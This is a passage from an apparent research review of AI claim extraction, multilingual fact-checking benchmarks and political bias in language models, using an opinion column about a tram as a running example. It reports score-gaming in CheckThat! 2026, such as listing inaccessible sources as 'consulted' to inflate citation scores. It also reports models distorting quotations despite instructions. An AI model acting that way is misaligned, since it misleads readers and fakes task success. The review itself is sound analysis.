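*OpenFact at CheckThat! 2025* (Sawiński, Węcel and Księżniak, 2025) provides the clearest evidence against the score. Its reference claim is that dandelion root can kill 98 per cent of cancer cells within 48 hours. A version that reversed the meaning, saying dandelion makes the cancer cells grow, scored 84 out of 100, while the paraphrase "Dandelion kills nearly all cancer cells in 2 days" scored 25.

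Attribution also lowers a claim's METEOR score. In another of their examples, a model reported that members of an Indian party had raised pro-Pakistan slogans at an airport. On a second pass it reworded the claim and added "allegedly", and its score fell from 17 to 11. An early prompt used by Pramov and colleagues often produced claims beginning "The post claims that", which lowered the score, so they changed the prompt to remove the phrase. A note on an opinion column needs such wording, but a team that tunes its system to METEOR will train it out.

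There is also no single right answer to compare a model's output with. Pramov and colleagues found the same post about Mike Pence in both the training and the test data, with two different references. One mentions only that Pence changed his Twitter banner to a picture of Biden and Harris, and the other adds that he unfollowed Trump. Sawiński and colleagues removed training examples for faults such as references that relied on a missing image or on facts not in the post, and used only about a third of the data.

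They found that having a model review and correct its own claims removed many factual errors but barely changed the METEOR score. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4o mini or Qwen3 and would presumably make fewer of these errors, but METEOR would be a poor way to test this.

### Three ways to get the tram column wrong

Extracting checkable claims can make them blander than what the author wrote. Claimify would turn "squandered" into "spent", and its coverage measure rewards this because it counts an unverifiable word in a claim as an error. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), a study of the AI summaries above Google's search results, uses an extraction prompt with the same policy. When a sentence mixes generic language with one specific fact, the model is instructed to extract only the fact.

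"The council has spent 40 million euros on a tram" works better as a search query than the original. But if a note under the column marks it "True", readers may think the waste has been confirmed, when only the price has. The blander claim also loses a factual part of the author's charge. "Squandered" implies that the city got little for its money, and a checker could at least compare the cost per passenger with that of similar lines.

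In "The council squandered 40 million euros on a tram", the word "squandered" is a judgement. If the system keeps it in the search query, the search will find an opposition councillor who agrees and a council report that lists the tram's benefits. The model will then have to choose between them, and either verdict would be a political opinion labelled as a fact-check.

How often a system extracts claims from sentences that contain none depends heavily on its instructions. DnD and SAFE have no instructions for such sentences. When tested on Copilot sentences that human annotators had marked as containing no factual claims, DnD correctly extracted nothing from only 2.7 per cent of them, SAFE from 6.5 per cent and Claimify from 88.3 per cent. DnD and SAFE would probably turn nearly every judgement in an opinion column into a claim to be checked.

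Claimify's version, "Rents doubled in the year the tram opened", leaves out the author's hint that the tram was to blame. Claimify's entailment test rules out adding the cause, because the author's sentence would still be true if rents had doubled for other reasons.

Fact-checkers often add the implied message. The overview's English example is a post that lists diseases without a vaccine after decades of research and ends, "Less than a year for a Covid vaccine?" Literal extraction yields a few statements about HIV, cancer and the common cold, some of them roughly right. The reference instead gives the post's message, that these other cases "should deter you from getting the Covid-19 vaccine". This wording is clumsy, and the Claimify guidelines would not count it as a factual claim because it is advice, but it does identify what the post was meant to persuade people of.

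So a system built to Claimify's standard would miss the hint about rents, and one trained on the CheckThat! references might state it as the author's claim even if the author didn't mean it. A tool for editors could avoid both mistakes by listing "the tram pushed up rents" separately as a possible implication to raise with the author, without giving a verdict on it.

### Closer to opinion writing

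No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured claim extraction on editorials or opinion columns. Metropolitansky and Larson list political speeches among the texts on which Claimify still needs testing. Copilot's answers are mostly earnest and explanatory. The CheckThat! posts have plenty of anger and sarcasm, but fact-checkers had already picked them out, so the systems never had to decide whether a post contained a claim worth checking, as they would with a column, which may contain ten such claims or none.

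The closest work on political argument is *Inductive Claims Extraction at Scale* (Chausson and Ross, 2026), which uses a language model to catalogue the claims in tweets about the 2020 American presidential election and the 2022 football World Cup. Chausson and Ross count both factual and evaluative statements as claims because they want to study which views occur together. They would catalogue "The council squandered 40 million euros" without checking whether it was true.

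*Integrating Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Capture Political Viewpoints* (2025) describes a system for news articles that stores each claim with the name of the person who made it and a link to the article. One of its examples is the British politician Yvette Cooper's charge that the Conservative government had "failed to get a grip" on Channel crossings. This format would suit the tram column because it could record "squandered" under the columnist's name while the 40 million euro figure is checked separately. However, the system looks for people whom a journalist quotes or paraphrases, so it would need to be adapted for writers who speak in their own voice.

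## True or false in thirty languages: the FactSpan experiment and later tests

After extracting a claim from a column, a system has to decide whether it is true. The largest multilingual experiment on this step uses a dataset called FactSpan. In *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*, Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) asked five language models to judge 61,514 claims, in 30 languages, that professional fact-checkers had already ruled on.

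The claims date from 2007 to 2024. About half come from an older multilingual collection and the rest from a feed of published fact-checks. The researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to remove claims that were too incomplete to check or that made sense only with a picture or video. Of the remaining claims, 38 per cent are in English and 14 per cent in Portuguese. Only 804 are in Serbian and 118 in Khmer.

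The models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B, and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Newer models have since replaced all five. The tested models received the claims in batches, could not search the web, and had to answer "true", "false" or "no verdict" without explanation. Because the fact-checkers had used many rating scales, the researchers reduced their verdicts to true and false, counting "mostly true" as true and "partly false" and "misleading" as false.

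### Accuracy and the claims left open

The *no-verdict rate* is the share of claims on which a model declines to say true or false. It affects what the accuracy figures mean, because Saju and colleagues calculated accuracy only on the claims that a model judged. They don't say so, but this must be the case for GPT-4o, which gave a verdict on 57 per cent of the claims and so can't have been right about 73 per cent of them. The last two columns of the table convert the published figures into shares of all claims, assuming the same method for every model. All figures are percentages.

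| Model | No verdict | Published accuracy | Right, of all claims | Wrong, of all claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 43.0 | 73.3 | 41.8 | 15.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16.6 | 69.4 | 57.9 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.4 | 63.8 | 57.2 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.6 | 54.6 | 40.6 | 33.8 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 36.7 | 53.4 | 33.8 | 29.5 |

GPT-4o was the most accurate on the claims it ruled on and made the fewest mistakes, but it gave the correct verdict on only 42 per cent of all claims, fewer than GPT-3.5. If an editor will check the claims the model leaves open, GPT-4o is the better choice, because an open claim takes the editor some time, while a wrong verdict could lead a newspaper to "correct" a true figure.

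A high no-verdict rate is sometimes the right result. For example, a model without a search engine cannot know how many people ride a new tram, so it should decline to give a verdict.

### Serbian, Arabic and Dutch

GPT-3.5 was wrong on 49.9 per cent of the Serbian claims it judged, 46 per cent of the Arabic ones and 41.9 per cent of the Polish ones, compared with 17.1 per cent in German and 12.5 per cent in Dutch. Some of this could reflect differences in topic, since it was also wrong more often about the economy and environment (37.1 per cent) than about health (21.9 per cent). But in a regression that accounted for topic and other features, the odds of a correct verdict in Arabic were still 0.43 times those in English. If the model were right 75 per cent of the time in English, that would mean about 56 per cent in Arabic.

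The regression can't remove every difference between the claims, because fact-checkers in different countries choose different kinds of claims to check. An organisation that debunks viral rumours checks almost only false claims, while one that rates politicians' statements also finds many true ones. A program that always answered "false" would score very well on the first organisation's claims and poorly on the second's, whatever the language. Saju and colleagues do not report how many claims were true in each language.

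Two example claims in their paper show the problem. The German one says that the coronavirus contains parts of HIV and therefore came from a laboratory. All five models correctly called it false, which takes no particular knowledge of Germany. The Serbian one says that the country's farm exports in early 2011 were 40 per cent higher than a year before. It was true, but GPT-3.5 called it false. A model would need to know Serbian trade statistics to get that right, and might do no better with an English translation.

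### Are opinions easier to check than facts?

All five models did better on claims worded as opinion than on claims worded as fact, by 10 to 19 percentage points, and the paper takes its title from this result. GPT-4o was 78.8 per cent accurate on the opinion claims and 64.8 per cent on the factual claims. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 77.1 and 58.2 per cent.

This probably isn't good news for anyone who wants to check opinion columns. GPT-3.5 assigned the labels, and it called 60 per cent of the claims opinions. The researchers checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 48, but the sample is so small that the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 86 to 99 per cent. Some of the published labels also look wrong. GPT-3.5 labelled the claim about the coronavirus and HIV an opinion, although it is a flat assertion. It gave the same label to "How much Italy and Europe spend on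 immigration", a headline that claims nothing.

The coronavirus example points to another problem, because GPT-3.5 supplied both the labels and the verdicts. If it tends to label dubious-sounding assertions as opinions, the "opinions" will include many claims that any model can easily reject.

Fact-checkers had already picked out every claim, as with the posts in the claim normalisation task, so the sample contains no pure opinions. One "opinion" is that Bernie Sanders's health plan would let Republican governors "take away Medicaid", the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. That is a partisan description of a policy, which a fact-checker can compare with the text of the plan. A sentence like "a city that cannot house its nurses has no business buying toys" would be in the data only if a fact-checker had picked out the part about nurses.

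Even with perfect labels, a model could produce the same gap without being able to check facts. Suppose that 80 per cent of the claims in each group are false. A program that calls every opinionated claim false and guesses at random on the others would score 80 per cent on opinionated claims and 50 per cent on factual ones, which is not far from GPT-3.5's result. If instead 85 per cent of the opinionated claims and 60 per cent of the factual ones were false, a program could ignore the wording, always answer "false", and score 85 and 60 per cent.

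Whether this happened depends on how many of the claims were false, and other datasets give mixed evidence. Truong and Tian (2026), in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*, describe a sample of 200 fact-checked English claims of which 46.5 per cent were false and 44 per cent true, so the claims fact-checkers publish aren't always mostly false. Saju and colleagues also cite a 2023 test by Hoes, Altay and Bermeo in which ChatGPT did better on true claims than on false ones, the opposite of what a habit of answering "false" would produce. Separate accuracy figures for true and false claims within each group would settle the question.

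Saju and colleagues suspect that the models judge a claim by its tone, formality and plausibility more than by knowledge of the facts. Their best evidence comes from claims about events after the models' training data ended. They tested a May 2024 version of GPT-4o on 1,970 such claims, published between August 2024 and February 2025. It gave a verdict on 917 of them and was right on 83.5 per cent of those, better than its score on the main dataset. Its training data can hardly have covered these events, so it must have relied on how the claims sounded, or on a tendency to answer "false".

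If a model treats heated wording as a sign of falsehood, it may label true figures in an angry column false. Researchers could test this by taking claims already known to be true or false, writing a neutral and an opinionated version of each, and comparing the verdicts. Saju and colleagues call for an experiment on the question. Until that is done, the possible bias is a second reason, besides better searches, to ask for a verdict on a neutral version of the columnist's sentence, with "spent" instead of "squandered".

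### The same claims in eight languages

To compare languages fairly, *Fair Fact-Checking* (Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues, 2026) used the same 1,500 claims in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish. The claims mix fact-checked news with encyclopedia facts. Half are true, so a program that always answers "false" gets half right in every language. Eight open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, judged the claims without searching the web.

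The researchers measured how well each model's confidence separates true claims from false ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely to be true than a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

Every model did better in English than in the other languages, by 0.046 on average. The gap was much wider for the smallest models. The 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, which is close to guessing. Mistral-7B fell from 0.834 in English to 0.646 in Portuguese, even though Portuguese is widely spoken. Language does affect verdicts, but the average gap is modest, and much of the spread in FactSpan probably comes from the choice of claims.

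The models often represented the right answer internally. Ahmad and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the small Llama's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a claim, and the classifier could separate true from false Arabic claims with a score of 0.871. But the model's last step, which turns this information into a verdict, had adapted to the way the model represents English.

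They explain this with a toy example. Suppose the last step looks only at the first of two coordinates. In English, true claims have a first coordinate of 2 and false claims −2, so every verdict is right. In Arabic, the true claims lie at (4, 7) and (6, 7) and the false ones at (4, 3) and (6, 3). The second coordinate separates them perfectly, but the last step sees only a 4 or a 6 in either case. The remedy is to move and turn the Arabic points until they lie where the English ones do:

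h′ = (h − μ_Arabic) R + μ_English

Here h is the point for one claim, each μ is the average point for a language, and R is a rotation that the researchers calculate from claims available in both languages. The Arabic average is (5, 5) and the English average is (0, 0). Subtracting the Arabic average moves the true claim from (4, 7) to (−1, 2), and a quarter turn clockwise takes it to (2, 1), where the last step classifies it as true.

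In real models, where the points have thousands of coordinates, the correction closed 75 per cent of the gap on average. The small Llama's Arabic score rose from 0.523 to 0.841. A newspaper could do this only with an open model it runs itself, because users can't access a commercial chatbot's activations.

### When the evidence is wrong

Models that search the web don't have to rely on memory, but they depend on what the search finds. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave models good evidence for 190 claims in each of four languages (English, German, Greek and Romanian) and then degraded the evidence in several ways. With good evidence, Llama 3.1 8B judged 80 per cent of the English claims correctly. With misleadingly edited evidence, it judged 16.84 per cent correctly (32 of 190). A model that ignored the evidence would almost certainly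 have done better, so Llama must have relied on the edited evidence.

The losses were larger in languages with less text for models to learn from. Machine-translating the Greek and Romanian claims into English recovered much, but not all, of the difference.

Shah also had a language model grade the reasoning behind the verdicts, and these grades fell more slowly than accuracy. Some wrong verdicts therefore came with reasoning that looked decent, which is a problem for an editor who reads the explanation to decide whether to trust the verdict.

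Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024. A current model would probably detect more of the doctored passages, but it would still need information about which sources have a stake in the matter, such as the council and its opponents in the tram case.

### Finding a fact-check or a study in another language

A system can also reuse an existing fact-check, perhaps one in another language. In 2025, SemEval, another annual series of competitions, included a task on finding such fact-checks. This approach works for talking points that circulate internationally, but it would not help with the tram example.

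Tests of such systems, including FactSpan, have often given the models English instructions whatever the language of the claims. This leaves out a difficulty that a Polish editor would face when writing to a chatbot in Polish. *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) therefore sets out a test with instructions in 21 languages. The test uses 16,000 pairs of a post and a fact-checked claim, half in the same language and half in different languages.

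Columnists also like to cite research without naming it. Struß and colleagues describe a CheckThat! 2026 task that deals with the same problem in social media posts. A system reads a post that mentions a study informally, such as "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work", and has to find the paper in a large collection. It gets 1 point if the right paper is first on its list, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to 1/5 for fifth, and nothing below that.

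*Claim2Source at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) reports average scores of 0.791 in French, 0.782 in English and 0.715 in German, which put the team first in French and English and second in German. A score of 0.782 means the right paper ranked first for between 56 and 78 per cent of the English posts. The French score was as high as the English one, although the organisers planned only about 1,500 annotated French pairs, against 15,699 English ones for training. But all three languages have plenty of text online, so the result may not extend to Serbian or Khmer. Someone still has to check whether the columnist described the paper correctly.

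### Numbers and half-truths

Another CheckThat! 2026 task covered claims with numbers or dates, in English, Spanish and Arabic. For each training claim, the organisers supplied evidence, along with 20 explanations written by GPT-4o mini, each ending in a verdict of true, false or conflicting. Teams built systems to rank the explanations and choose a final verdict.

An example on the page for CheckThat! Lab's *Task 2* shows how the explanations go wrong. The claim concerns a photograph from an alleged hack, and the correct label is "conflicting". The evidence did not mention the photograph. Of 15 verdicts, nine were "false" and six "conflicting", so the system chose "false". Several explanations lean towards "false" even though they state that nothing confirms or refutes the claim.

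Sinha and Shrestha (2026) report results for English and Arabic in *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026*. Their best English system had an F1 of 0.89 on false claims and 0.72 on true ones, but none of their systems scored above 0.18 on conflicting claims. Their macro-F1 was 0.85 in Arabic and 0.59 in English. This doesn't mean that Arabic was easier, because the Arabic test set had no conflicting claims. Without conflicting claims, the English average is 0.81.

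The weakness matters because conflicting claims are common in columns. "Rents doubled" is conflicting if it is nearly right for new lettings but far off for existing tenancies. A system with these scores would most likely call it true or false, giving the columnist or the council good reason to complain.

Splitting claims into parts lowered the English macro-F1 from 0.59 to 0.56, possibly because Sinha and Shrestha gave each part the whole claim's verdict in training. If a claim is labeled conflicting because one half is true and the other false, this teaches the system the wrong label for both halves.

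### Writing the whole fact-check

The step that CheckThat! added in 2026, writing a complete fact-checking article, was in English only. Systems received a claim, the verdict of a professional fact-checker and the documents that the fact-checker had used, 7.8 on average, and had to produce an article with citations. The final score is the average of four measures:

- how far the article and the expert's article imply each other, according to a small language model that compares them in blocks of three sentences;
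- citation recall, the share of cited sentences that their sources support;
- citation precision, which also requires that every source cited for a sentence is needed;
- the share of the supplied sources that the article cites anywhere.

The organisers' baseline prompted GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (Hasan, Anik and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model plans the article, writes it and revises weak drafts, and a separate program then checks the citations. *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes the second-place system, in which no language model writes any prose. Truong and Tian took third place with Llama 3.1 8B.

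| System | Agreement with the expert's article | Citation precision | Citation recall | Sources cited | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini (baseline) | 0.298 | 0.223 | 0.240 | 0.329 | 0.272 |
| Hasan and colleagues | 0.245 | 0.337 | 0.339 | 0.394 | 0.329 |
| Truong and Tian | 0.295 | 0.240 | 0.276 | 0.902 | 0.428 |
| Galat and Rizoiu | 0.34 (from the average) | 0.299 | 0.299 | 0.996 | 0.484 |

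Galat and Rizoiu's program fills in a template. It writes an opening sentence, then one sentence per source in the form "According to [website], [a sentence copied from it]", and then a conclusion. It runs the same small model that the organisers used to judge citations and looks for a sentence in each source that the model accepts. When the researchers had language models write the articles instead, the score fell by 0.026 with an 8-billion-parameter model and by 0.070 with a larger one. The template's articles are unappealing to read, so the drop is better evidence about the scoring than about the models.

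Truong and Tian's high score for sources has a similar explanation. Some of the supplied documents were empty or contained only menus and cookie notices. Their program added a sentence at the end of the article listing these as sources that "were consulted but could not be accessed", and each one counted as cited. They acknowledge that they did this for the score, and such a sentence would be misleading in a newspaper.

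The winning system scored 0.062 higher than Galat and Rizoiu's, mostly because of better citations (0.671 against 0.299). Galat and Rizoiu suspect that it left out citations the judge would probably reject.

In a comparison that Truong and Tian describe, professional fact-checkers preferred human-written articles to those of QRAFT, an earlier system of this kind built on GPT-4o. According to Struß and colleagues, the main fault of the machine-written articles was the lack of a coherent argument from the evidence to the verdict. Stronger models have appeared since, and most of these teams used small ones, so we can't judge from their results how well current models would do.

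The competition also makes the job easier than it would be with a column, because the systems get the correct verdict in advance. With a new column, a system would have to write from its own verdict, which could be wrong. Hasan and colleagues prepared for this by instructing their model to point out any conflict between the evidence and the verdict, not explain it away. A newspaper would need the same instruction, but none of the four measures directly rewards a system for following it.

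## Political slant in a model's own judgements

A model's political lean would matter most in borderline verdicts, like the one on "Rents doubled". Researchers test for it by having models label the politics of news articles, changing the supposed author of a text, or asking models for their own opinions. A model can look neutral on one of these tests and slanted on another.

### Labelling news as left, right or centre

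Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, gave nine models 12,000 news articles, split evenly between left, centre and right according to AllSides, an American company that rates the political lean of the news. Each model saw the headline, the text and a few labelled examples, and had to answer left, centre or right.

The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the AllSides label on 48 per cent of the articles, with a kappa of 0.22. A program that always answered "centre" would match 33 per cent, and Ministral 3 did no better.

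The commercial models' main mistake was to call too many articles centrist. Claude and GPT-5 did so less than the others, which helps explain why they scored best. Three of the four small open models made the same mistake less often. The fourth, Llama 3.1, tended to place articles too far to the right. Kennedy and colleagues call this a left-wing bias, presumably because an observer on the left sees centrist articles as right-wing.

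The commercial models, apart from DeepSeek, also largely agreed with one another, so an editor who asks a second chatbot to confirm the first one's label is not getting a very independent opinion.

In the second half of the experiment, the same models wrote four summaries of each of 1,000 other articles, one faithful to the article and one each from the centre, the left and the right. Each summary was about 100 tokens (roughly 75 words). Gemini 3 Pro, one of the nine models, then labelled every summary. The figures in the table are percentages, and the 47 for Gemini follows from its published kappa.

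| Model | News articles labelled as AllSides did | "Left" summaries judged left | "Right" summaries judged right | "Centrist" summaries judged centrist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48 | 85 | 61 | 97 |
| GPT-5 | 48 | 89 | 61 | 94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47 | 64 | 53 | 95 |
| Grok 4 | 43 | 95 | 83 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41 | 25 | 7 | 91 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40 | 12 | 7 | 89 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 | 52 | 32 | 95 |
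| Phi 4 mini | 35 | 17 | 10 | 91 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 34 | 72 | 17 | 94 |

A model that labels many articles centrist doesn't necessarily write centrist summaries. Grok 4, like the other commercial models, called too many articles centrist, but it wrote the most strongly slanted summaries when asked for slant. Llama and Qwen used the labels "left" and "right" more than the other small open models did, yet few of their slanted summaries came across as slanted. Every model was worse at writing from the right than from the left. The judge can't fully explain this gap, since it recognised 83 per cent of Grok's right-wing summaries.

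These figures show what the models write when asked for a slant. The faithful summaries are closer to what a newspaper would want, and Gemini's labels for them matched the AllSides labels of the original articles only 38 to 44 per cent of the time. Gemini matched AllSides on only about 47 per cent of the full articles, so even a perfect copy of each article would have scored about 47 per cent. The summaries may have lost very little slant, or they may have lost a lot that Gemini can't detect.

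Kennedy and colleagues attribute the pull towards the centre to safety training, which tends to make models cautious about politics. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the training, so they can't separate its effect from that of other differences between the models.

This does not show that models fail on half of all opinion columns, because a column's politics are more explicit than a news article's and so may be easier to label. But a model that errs towards the centre will present a committed argument as a moderate one, and readers would see the error if a newspaper published the labels, as the Los Angeles Times did with its opinion pieces in 2025.

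Other experiments have found that models lean left when they write articles themselves. In *Fair or Framed?*, seven models wrote 10,850 news articles from sets of opinions on 31 topics. The articles leaned left, and neutral ones were rare even when the opinions supplied were balanced. The models also changed between 33 and 38 per cent of the quotations so that a supporter of a view appeared to oppose it, although their instructions prohibited distortion. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025), in which eight models assessed political articles they had written, also found a preference for Democratic over Republican positions.

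The difference from the summaries is probably due to the task. A model summarizing an article can follow the original wording, while a model writing an article from a list of opinions must decide which to put first and how to phrase them. Writing a reply to a column is closer to the second task.

### The same text with a different author

Germani and Spitale tested whether a model judges a text differently when only its supposed author changes (*Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, *Science Advances*, November 2025). They used OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large, all since superseded.

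Four models each wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, from mask rules to Taiwan's sovereignty, for a total of 4,800. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement on a scale from 0 to 1 under ten conditions, which gave 192,000 judgements. In one condition the prompt named no author. In the other nine it attributed the statement to "a person", to a person from China, France or the United States, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models by name.

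When the prompt named no author, average agreement was above 90 per cent for every pairing of writer and rater. Germani and Spitale take this as evidence against the popular idea that Grok is libertarian, OpenAI's models are "woke" and DeepSeek is pro-Chinese. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the prompt asked for "the right position to hold" in one paragraph, and models tend to answer such a request with a cautious position that most people could accept. The four models would also agree with one another if they all had the same lean.

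The models agreed less with a statement when the prompt attributed it to "a person from China". DeepSeek's agreement fell most, by 6.2 percentage points over all topics compared with prompts that named no author. The drop was much larger on the three international politics topics (Taiwan, Ukraine and Gaza): 24.4 points for DeepSeek, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for o3-mini. Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not statistically significant. On Gaza, however, DeepSeek agreed slightly more when the statement was attributed to a Chinese author.

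Some individual ratings reversed completely, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek rated a statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85 per cent when the author was "a person" and at 0 when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Similarly, Grok 2's rating of a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95 per cent to 0 when the author was described as American.

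So the rating no longer measured whether the statement was right, but whether it suited its author. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models assume people share their government's position and then judge the text from that position.

Columns are signed, usually with a photograph and a line about the writer's job, and a tool that reads the whole web page will read these too. The models' shortcut would most harm writers who hold unexpected views, such as a farmer who opposes farm subsidies or a trade unionist who opposes a strike. Such columns are often worth publishing because of who wrote them. The models might also treat the tram column differently depending on whether an opposition councillor or a transport engineer had signed it.

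That last step is a guess, because the experiment tested nationalities, not names, professions or parties. It also asked models how far they agreed with a statement, which is a more subjective question than whether a tram carries 900 people a day. The experiment had no human comparison group, although people also judge a text partly by its source.

Still, the precaution takes little effort. The press release on Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, a German science news service, recommends asking the same question with and without the source and treating any change in the answer as a warning. For a column, an editor could remove the byline before the model checks the facts, then restore it for a separate check on whether the author has an undisclosed interest in the tram. Removing the byline won't hide everything about the author, since columnists often write sentences such as "As a nurse, I…".

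Whether the text was attributed to a person or a machine mattered far less. Attributing a statement to an unnamed language model changed each model's average agreement by less than one point. Spitale concluded that models should be "useful assistants, but never judges", according to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work.

### The same question in another language

A newspaper that publishes in several languages also needs to know whether a model's political slant changes with the language. In *Framing Political Bias in Multilingual LLMs Across Pakistani Languages*, Nadeem, Dras and Naseem (2025) tested 13 models for this in Urdu, Punjabi, Sindhi, Pashto and Balochi.

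They used the Political Compass, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They adapted the statements to Pakistani politics and had three native speakers per language verify the translations. The models answered in their own words, and a classifier labelled each answer as strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree.

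Most models came out as left-wing and libertarian, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of how their answers change with language. In one passage, OpenAI's GPT models move from libertarian-left in English to authoritarian-left in the Pakistani languages. In another, answers in Urdu, Punjabi and Sindhi move towards the authoritarian right, although the same page describes Sindhi answers as consistently libertarian-left. Both accounts include a shift towards authoritarian answers on social questions, at least for some models in some languages.

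Even that shift may not come from the language, because the English answers were to the original questionnaire and the others were to the adapted one, which worded the questions differently.

The scoring could also create differences between languages. Each score is the value of the classifier's label (10 for "strongly agree", 5 for "agree", -5 for "disagree" and -10 for "strongly disagree") multiplied by the classifier's confidence. A cut-off then turns the score back into one of the four answers. If the classifier is 90 per cent sure of "strongly agree", the score is 9. At 45 per cent, the score is 4.5, which could count as "agree". Every model would therefore look more moderate in a language that the classifier handles badly.

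Nadeem and colleagues also acknowledge that the questionnaire comes from Western political thought and fits Islamic law or tribal governance poorly, and that the models gave only one answer to each prompt. They add that they left out widely used languages such as Arabic and French, which might have helped to separate the effect of language from that of culture.

Other studies disagree about whether the language of a question affects a model's answers. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) contrasts two of them. Durmus and colleagues found that models gave Western answers whether the questions were in English, Russian, Chinese or Turkish, while Helwe and colleagues found that language had a strong influence. Both studies relied on machine translation, which can reverse the stance of a question. Asking "do you disagree or agree" instead of "do you agree or disagree"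 can also change the answer.

A model can be politically slanted even if its answers are consistent across languages. *Model Audit*, a website that compares models' answers to Chinese and English prompts, found only a small gap between the two for DeepSeek V4 Pro on questions about China. The gap was small because the English answers already strongly favoured the Chinese government.

These tests all ask a model for its own opinion, but a newspaper would use it to handle someone else's. Whether a model gives libertarian-left or centrist answers to a questionnaire might not predict how accurately it summarises or quotes a conservative column. Kennedy and colleagues found that labelling and writing diverged within the same model, and answering a questionnaire is even less like either task. The test by Nadeem and colleagues that came closest to journalism had four models write more than 400,000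 headlines for and against 11 causes. On the death penalty, Claude and Gemini mostly used a moral frame, while GPT-4 and DeepSeek preferred a policy frame. A difference like that could change how a column reads in summary without changing the model's position on the compass.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

In late 2025, two developers published tests built around open-ended requests. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) criticises multiple-choice questionnaires for covering only a narrow part of what people do with a chatbot. OpenAI's test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic that range from angry liberal through neutral to angry conservative.

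GPT-5, acting as grader, scores each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) and looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view;
- amplifying the user's slant;
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own;
- covering one side where several are legitimate;
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias, while angry ones produced moderate bias, more so when they were liberal than when they were conservative. The results for angry questions are more relevant to opinion writing, because a column resembles an angry question more than a neutral one.

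OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. It notes that this is partly because few people ask politically slanted questions. The figure is therefore a poor guide to bias in a tool that handles only opinion columns.

Dismissing the user's view is counted as a fault, and it includes putting the user's words in scare quotes, which could discourage good practice. A note on the tram column has to put "squandered" in quotation marks to show whose word it is, and a model that had learned to avoid such marks would find it harder to attribute the word.

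Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in a pair come from opposite sides, such as a request for a persuasive essay supporting a Democratic health policy and a request for one supporting a Republican policy. A model is even-handed if it helps both sides with similar depth, evidence and engagement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses and rated 97 per cent of pairs as even-handed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 per cent for Grok 4, 95 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, 89 per cent for GPT-5 and 66 per cent for Llama 4.

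The gaps between the top four are too small to matter. The conditions also differed, since the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standing instructions, which call for balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran with no standing instructions.

Using a Claude model as grader is an obvious concern, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample. The two graders agreed on 92 per cent of individual judgements about even-handedness, compared with 85 per cent for human graders in a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and people disagreed, while Claude marked such pairs down because one side hadn't received the help it asked for.

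In the 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which share one underlying model, Anthropic reports 98.3 per cent even-handedness without standing instructions, up from 94.9 per cent for Mythos 5. The gain came mainly from requests for humorous stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user of a view.

Neither developer has published results in other languages. OpenAI began with American English and says early results suggest the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, but it gives no figures. Anthropic's 2025 test focused on American politics. The 2026 system card lists seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean, for its tests of harmful requests, but none for the political test.

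The tests also omit the steps a fact-checking tool would perform. OpenAI excluded answers that use web search, where the choice of sources can introduce a slant. Dai, Cao and colleagues found in *Media Source Matters More Than Content* that models asked about political subjects cited left-leaning outlets notably more often. Neither developer gave a model a finished column and checked whether it treated left-wing and right-wing authors alike. A newspaper could use Anthropic's method to do this, by taking pairs of columns on opposite sides of the same question, planting errors of the same size in both, and recording which ones the tool finds.

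### Who decides what is neutral

Such a test works because someone has planted the same errors on both sides. Real columns don't come in matched pairs, and one side may get more facts wrong.

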